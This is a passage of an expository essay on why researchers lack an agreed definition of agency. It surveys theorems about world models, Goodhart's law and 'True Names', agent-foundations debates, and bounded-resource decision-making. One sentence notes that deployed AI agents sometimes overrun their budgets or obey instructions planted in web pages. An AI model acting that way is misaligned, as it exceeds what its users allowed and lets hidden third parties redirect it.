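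Their framework also shows how closely the attributed beliefs depend on the goal. Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once, and it has a 90% chance of succeeding at its first step. If it succeeds, it enters room X, where button A would bring another success. If it fails, it enters room Y, where button B would bring its first. It can't tell the rooms apart. Pressing B is best because it raises the chance of at least one success from 90% to 100%, whereas pressing A leaves that chance unchanged. To explain this choice by the system's beliefs about which room it is in and its wish to succeed from now on, we have to say it is sure that it is in Y, although it is probably in X. McGregor and colleagues use the term value-laden filtering for this kind of updating, in which the system updates both on what it senses and on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded.

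Like the triviality objection, their doubt is weaker if we restrict which beliefs and goals we may attribute. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rank interpretations by how natural or useful they are, although Dennett thought the intentional stance was much more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect the answer lies in limits on memory and other resources.

Such limits can change which behaviour counts as ideal. Suppose a driver has to pass one exit and take the next, but can't tell the exits apart or remember passing one. The driver will fail by always exiting or by always driving on. If the driver continues with probability q at each exit, the chance of success is q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of ¼ when q is ½. So the only best policy for this driver, unlike one with a memory, is to toss a fair coin at each exit.

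### Different meanings of "model"

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people apply the term "world model" to many things, including learned simulators, programs that generate video and systems that predict both observations and actions. The theorems differ just as much:

| Result | What it starts from | What the "model" is | Converse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | outcomes with the lowest entropy, without needless complexity | one response for each state | false |
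| Wentworth's repair | the best decisions in many tasks | stored probabilities of hidden states | true |
| Virgo and colleagues | staying within a good set | beliefs that an observer attributes | true, but nearly a restatement |
| Richens and colleagues | a good chance of success at many goals | probabilities that we can calculate from the policy | false, though a model is enough for planning |
| McGregor and colleagues | deterministic behaviour | an imagined environment with a goal | true |

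Most of these theorems assume that an agent performs well and conclude that it has some structure. In 1936 and 1937, logicians could link one-way results about computability in a circle, because each proof ended with the class of functions from which the next one began.

The theorems about agents don't converge in this way. The thermostat has beliefs by Virgo and colleagues' definition, but the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't apply to it because nobody can give it a new goal. The contrary robot's policy encodes an accurate model of the door, but the robot performs as badly as it can. The teleo-environment that explains the stone doesn't have to resemble any place where stones are found.

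Wentworth's repair and the theorem of Richens and colleagues are the closest match. Both recover a probability by finding the point at which the best choice changes, which is a price in the first and a number of openings in the second. In both, one simple task reveals very little, and recovering the probabilities in full takes a wide range of tasks. But the trader's probabilities are about a hidden state of the world, while the robot's are about what its actions will do in a world it can fully see.

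## What the lack of an agreed definition of agency indicates

Definitions of agency differ even on whether a thermostat is an agent, and the theorems about agents don't prove these definitions equivalent, as the theorems of 1936 and 1937 did for definitions of computability. Researchers explain this in four main ways. Some think that nobody has found the right concept yet, and others think that computability was unusually easy to define and so makes a poor precedent. Agency may also be like life, which biologists can explain in detail without an agreed definition. Or people may need different definitions for different purposes.

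### The right concept may still be missing

Agent foundations is a small research field that looks for a mathematical theory of agents, mostly in the hope of making future AI systems safe. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compares the field's present state with the study of computation before Turing. He and Elizabeth discuss the comparison in a dialogue about how new fields get their first shared framework. Mathematicians accepted Turing's account of an effective method because they recognized in it what they had meant by the term. Altair expects a theory of agents to succeed in the same way, rather than by predicting new data.

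Altair also writes that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this because Turing's paper was about Hilbert's Entscheidungsproblem, and Altair admitted to not being very confident. The correction matters because logicians could tell from Hilbert's problem how broad a definition of computability had to be, and researchers who study agency have no single problem from which to judge this.

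John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) proposes a test for definitions based on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people try hard to maximize it. In a story Wentworth retells, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless nails. When they rewarded it for weight, they got big lumps of steel. A mathematical definition passes the test if it still works as intended under this kind of pressure, and Wentworth calls such a definition a "True Name".

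His example is an electronic device that leaks radio signals. Engineers might require the leaked signal to have zero correlation with the device's secret signal. Suppose that the secret signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the device leaks X². The correlation is zero, because X and X³ both average 0, but anyone who receives a 0 knows that X is 0. A better requirement is that the mutual information, which measures how many bits one signal reveals about another, be zero. The leak in this example fails that requirement because it reveals about 0.92 bits. If the mutual information is zero, no listener can learn anything about the secret signal from the radio signal alone.

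A reader of the post noticed that much depends on the word "alone". Suppose the secret is a random bit, the device's power consumption is another random bit, and the radio sends 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. Neither the radio signal nor the power consumption reveals anything about the secret by itself, but someone who measures both can work it out. The remedy is to apply the requirement to everything an adversary can observe, taken together. So even a very good definition needs someone to draw the boundary correctly, and where to draw the boundary is one of the choices that make up a frame for agency.

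Wentworth doesn't need a definition to be exact. If a measure is never wrong by more than 1 point, the option that scores highest on it is at most 2 points worse than the best one. The problem is measures that are accurate in familiar situations but badly wrong elsewhere. To accept a definition as the True Name of agency, he would want a proof, backed by experiments, that whatever meets it also has the other properties we expect of agents. Unrestricted expected utility maximization fails this test because a stone meets the definition but lacks those properties.

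If Altair and Wentworth are right, someone will eventually state a definition that includes the successful parts of current definitions as special cases or approximations. A proof that no definition can capture all the properties we expect of agents would count against them. A long search without success would too, but only weakly. Suppose such a definition has a 50% chance of existing and, if it exists, each year's work has a 5% chance of finding it. After ten years without success, the chance that it exists would still be 37%, and after twenty years it would be 26%. Altair had been working on the problem for a little over three years and did not yet have a theory to check.

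Altair saw no use for experiments at that stage, partly because powerful agents "don't exist" and existing models do not show the phenomenon in question. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, October 2026) describes deployed AI agents that pursue goals for long periods, choose their own subgoals, and sometimes overrun their budgets or obey instructions planted in a web page. These agents may not be powerful in Altair's sense, but a theory of agency should help explain them.

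### Computability may have been a lucky case

In the longest comment under Altair's post, a critic argues that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that happened to have a neat formal version. The critic cites the AI researcher Connor Leahy, who had doubted that there is a single correct way to do philosophy and contrasted it with computation, where people did find a deep equivalence. Leahy was not discussing agency. The critic adds that we remember the few elegant theories that turned out to describe the world and forget the rest. Anyone who groups agency with computation is therefore assuming that agency also has a neat formal version, which is what they need to show.

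The critic also quotes an older argument about early astronomers. Some looked for a simple curve and tried circles, while others might have said that nature is too messy for any formula. The people who finally explained the planets' motions continued the work of those who tried circles. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had answered that planets are a favourable example, and that someone who wants to know what makes a new business succeed will learn more by trying things than by writing elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications. But Ngo then commented on Altair's post that he had changed his mind "dramatically" and now thinks we should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

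Another commenter defended Altair by listing ideas that came largely from armchair reasoning, including relativity, information theory and Turing machines. This commenter pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few great successes can justify many failures. The critic replied that these ideas lasted only because people later tested them. That is a good point about relativity but a weaker one about Turing machines, since no experiment established that the 1930s definitions of computability are equivalent.

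I think it is fair to say that both sides overstate their case.

The critic is right that Turing's success in defining computability is no evidence that researchers will agree on a definition of agency. But calling that success a "one-off" is too strong, because researchers also quickly accepted Shannon's definition of information, and definitions of several other mathematical notions agree at least in part.

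Mateusz Bagiński, who also commented on the post, says the theory of agents might turn out like the theory of computation or like the study of complex systems, where people can prove some things but have to observe or simulate the rest. Patterns in the data can then guide the theory. Under Kleiber's law, for example, an animal's energy use grows as its mass to the power ¾, so an animal 16 times as heavy uses about 8 times as much energy. Biologists found this pattern by measurement, and Geoffrey West and his colleagues later derived it from the way branching networks, such as blood vessels, carry supplies through a body.

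If agency is like this, researchers who measure many real systems should find regularities that nobody had derived, and general definitions should keep failing on some of those systems. A definition worked out by reasoning alone that correctly predicted something new about existing systems would be evidence against this view. One commenter offers a possible example from the theory behind AIXI, which weights every sequence by the programs that could produce it. The commenter had predicted that language models would approximate this weighting reasonably well without extra training, and they apparently do. The commenter calls this evidence very loose. It also concerns prediction, while AIXI's difficulties begin when it has to act.

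### Agency may be like life

Researchers influenced by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that started much of this work, often say "We are confused about agency". In *We are confused about agency*, Cole Wyeth is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong word. Statistics, economics, game theory and other fields study agents and share powerful tools such as probability theory. Wyeth thinks these fields probably already contain most of the concepts we need, though few people know enough of them to see how they connect.

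On this view, agency resembles life. Living things share a history of natural selection, nearly all store genetic information in DNA, and thermodynamics limits them all, but they work by many different mechanisms. Agents likewise solve common problems in similar ways, though their mechanisms vary. When a commenter listed some twenty cases, Wyeth counted a robot arm, an ant swarm and the company Amazon as agents, but not evolution. Wyeth considered a thermostat a very weak agent or not an agent, and thought it was sometimes useful to treat the United Kingdom as one. Wyeth calls agents an "empirical cluster" of systems that share properties such as learning and planning, and doesn't expect a sharp boundary.

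Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another researcher in the field, replied that a large literature proves little, because biology had one before Darwin. Even in 1900, biologists did not know that genes form networks in which they switch one another on and off. Wyeth answered that biology before Darwin lacked even a partial answer to some of its central questions, such as where species come from. Wyeth described Lamarck as a contemporary of Darwin's who soon supplied a partly right answer. But Lamarck's main book on the subject appeared in 1809, fifty years before Darwin's. A biologist working between the two might have thought that the field already had its main concepts, so Benson-Tilsen's warning still applies.

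Ngo objected on different grounds. He thinks expected utility maximization is a real theory of agency, but with enough anomalies to suggest that a much better one remains to be found, as anomalies in physics did before Einstein. Wyeth replied that the theory works quite well for ideal agents and that there is no reason to expect a clean theory of bounded agents, which have limited time, memory and information. Several theories may each cover a different aspect of bounded agents. Ngo accepted that his argument assumes a clean theory exists.

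A third critic argued that any theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits are relaxed. Wyeth pointed out that this tells us what a clean theory would look like if there were one, but not that there is one. A chess example supports Wyeth. Suppose two programs can each examine 1,100 positions, and there are 30 possible moves in every position:

- One program considers every move, and can look two moves ahead (30 + 900 = 930 positions).
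- The other considers only the three most promising moves, and can look six moves ahead (3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,092 positions).

If two game players widen and deepen their search as their budgets grow, both will eventually play perfectly. When each can search only 1,100 positions, they play differently, and which plays better depends on whether the danger lies in an unlikely move or a distant one. We therefore can't work out how a limited player should use its search from how an ideal player would play.

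Wyeth would be wrong if someone found a compact theory of bounded agents that explained the existing theories as special cases. The comparison with life would also fail if learning, planning and steering towards targets occurred together no more often than expected by chance.

### Definitions may have to follow purposes

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper that they updated in July 2026, write that definitions of agency vary with the purposes for which people introduce them. Instead of looking for a canonical definition, they describe a system by how far it can do seven things:

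1. represent its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it;
2. have goals and use its resources to pursue them;
3. work out how good the results of an action are likely to be;
4. choose an action and start it;
5. plan ahead and monitor itself;
6. learn when results differ from what it expected;
7. do all this without outside control.

A sponge larva can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef, but it can't plan, so its agency profile is low. A grain of sand might drift along the same path without being an agent at all.

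Profiles give a clear ranking of two systems only when one is at least as high as the other on every capacity. If the seven capacities varied independently, the chance that one of two random systems was ahead on all seven would be 2 × (½)⁷, or 1 in 64. For the other 63 in 64 pairs, the ranking would depend on how much weight we gave each capacity, and so on our purpose. But Chai and Railton also call the capacities a "functional kind", because together they let a system pursue a goal in changing circumstances. If so, systems with more of one capacity should usually have more of the others, and many more pairs should have a clear ranking. Researchers could measure the share of pairs with a clear ranking in a large sample of systems. A share near 1 in 64 would suggest that "agency" is a label for separate abilities, while a share near 100% would suggest that a single scale is enough.

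In *agency is not a natural kind*, SJ Beard regards agency as a lens that people have built to make sense of complicated behaviour. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is and not just what interests us. Beard compares agency with personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. On Beard's view, when we ask whether a system is an agent, we want to know how it makes decisions and acts on them, and the word "agent" summarizes the answers well for people but perhaps badly for AI systems. One commenter objected that, on W. V. Quine's view, any category that is useful in science is natural enough, so agency qualifies as well as many concepts in biology do. Beard accepted that our interests help to decide what counts as a clear boundary, which brings Beard's position close to Wyeth's.

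Another group of researchers proposes to survey how different fields use the word "agent" and to have an expert in each field correct the results. In their early, unchecked comparison of six fields, including control theory, behavioural economics and developmental biology, pursuing goals was the only feature that all six required. A reader warned that a table of ticks hides the interesting part, which is how the same feature differs between fields. Memory, for instance, is a state in control theory but may be the genome in biology, and cognitive scientists divide it into several kinds. The reader would prefer a guide for translating between the fields' formal notions. We would also need such a guide to find out whether their definitions agree.

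Wyeth thinks safety researchers should work on particular puzzles, such as what it means for a system to let people correct it. Benson-Tilsen replies that a mind can change itself, so without a general understanding of minds we can't tell which of its features will last. This is a reason not to settle for separate definitions, because one that suits today's purpose might describe a feature the system will soon discard.

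If purposes explain the disagreements, definitions written for the same purpose should agree. The evidence for this is poor. Yudkowsky, Flint, Wentworth, and Hubinger and colleagues all worked on AI safety, but their definitions of optimization disagree about a ball in a bowl and a table of chess moves. Their purposes plausibly differed in detail, since Yudkowsky wanted to measure results and Hubinger and colleagues wanted to predict how trained models will behave. But if we invent a new purpose for every disagreement, nothing can count against the explanation. To test it, researchers would have to state their purposes before they compare their definitions.

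### Whether there is one ideal agent

The 1930s definitions of computability that idealized a clerk as having unlimited paper and time turned out to agree. Altair's hope is more plausible if agents can also be idealized in a single way. Wyeth thinks expected utility maximization describes ideal agents quite well, but people who accept it still disagree about Newcomb's problem, and AIXI's behaviour depends on the choice of universal machine.

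A theorem that all reasonable choices lead to the same behaviour in the long run would show that the ideal is stable. It would have to be about an agent other than AIXI, perhaps one that explores more. It would also need a definition of "reasonable" that doesn't simply exclude the choices that cause trouble.

### Whether limits belong in the definition

Logicians got a simple theory by ignoring the clerk's limits. Foster instead treats limited resources as part of agency. He follows the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that real decision-makers look for an option that is good enough because they can't find the best. On Foster's account, an agent has a goal, a memory, a way of generating courses of action, and a set of possible observations and actions. It also decides how much time, money and computation to spend on deciding. Foster says this is not yet a formal model.

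A small calculation shows why a formal model is hard to find. Suppose that the right answer to a question is worth 10 points, that each minute of thought costs 1 point, and that each minute halves the chance of being wrong:

| Minutes of thought | Chance of being right | Points, after the cost of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 |
| 2 | 75% | 5.5 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 5.75 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 5.375 |

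Thinking for three minutes is best. But if working out this table takes two minutes, an agent that does so first ends up with only 3.75 points, while one that always thinks for two minutes out of habit gets 5.5. Deciding whether to work out the table also takes time, as does deciding whether to make that decision. An agent with unlimited, instant computation doesn't have this problem.

A designer can avoid the regress by doing the calculation in advance and giving the agent the best program its machine can run. Which program is best then depends on the machine's speed and memory. Wyeth's doubts about a clean theory would look mistaken if someone found a standard for agents, as coarse as polynomial time is for speed, under which we could translate a good program for one machine into a good program for any other. A proof that no such standard exists would support those doubts.

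### Whether everyone means the same thing

Logicians in the 1930s could disagree about how to define computability and still agree that particular functions, such as Ackermann's, were computable. People who study agents don't agree on whether thermostats, companies or tables of chess moves are agents. If some of them are asking how a system works inside and others are asking what it tends to bring about, they are defining different properties, as different as weight and volume, and there is no reason to expect their definitions to agree.

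One way to find out whether agency is a single notion is to ask researchers from several fields to sort the same list of systems into agents and non-agents, without showing them any definitions. If they mostly agree across fields, there is probably one notion to define. If their answers differ by field, each field may need its own definition. If people within a field disagree just as much, the word may be too vague to define even within one field. Wyeth's verdicts are a start, but they come from one person. Even wide agreement would not show that the judges were right, since Kreisel's objection about shared errors applies to people as well as to definitions, and the judges might all overlook agents that act too slowly for anyone to notice.
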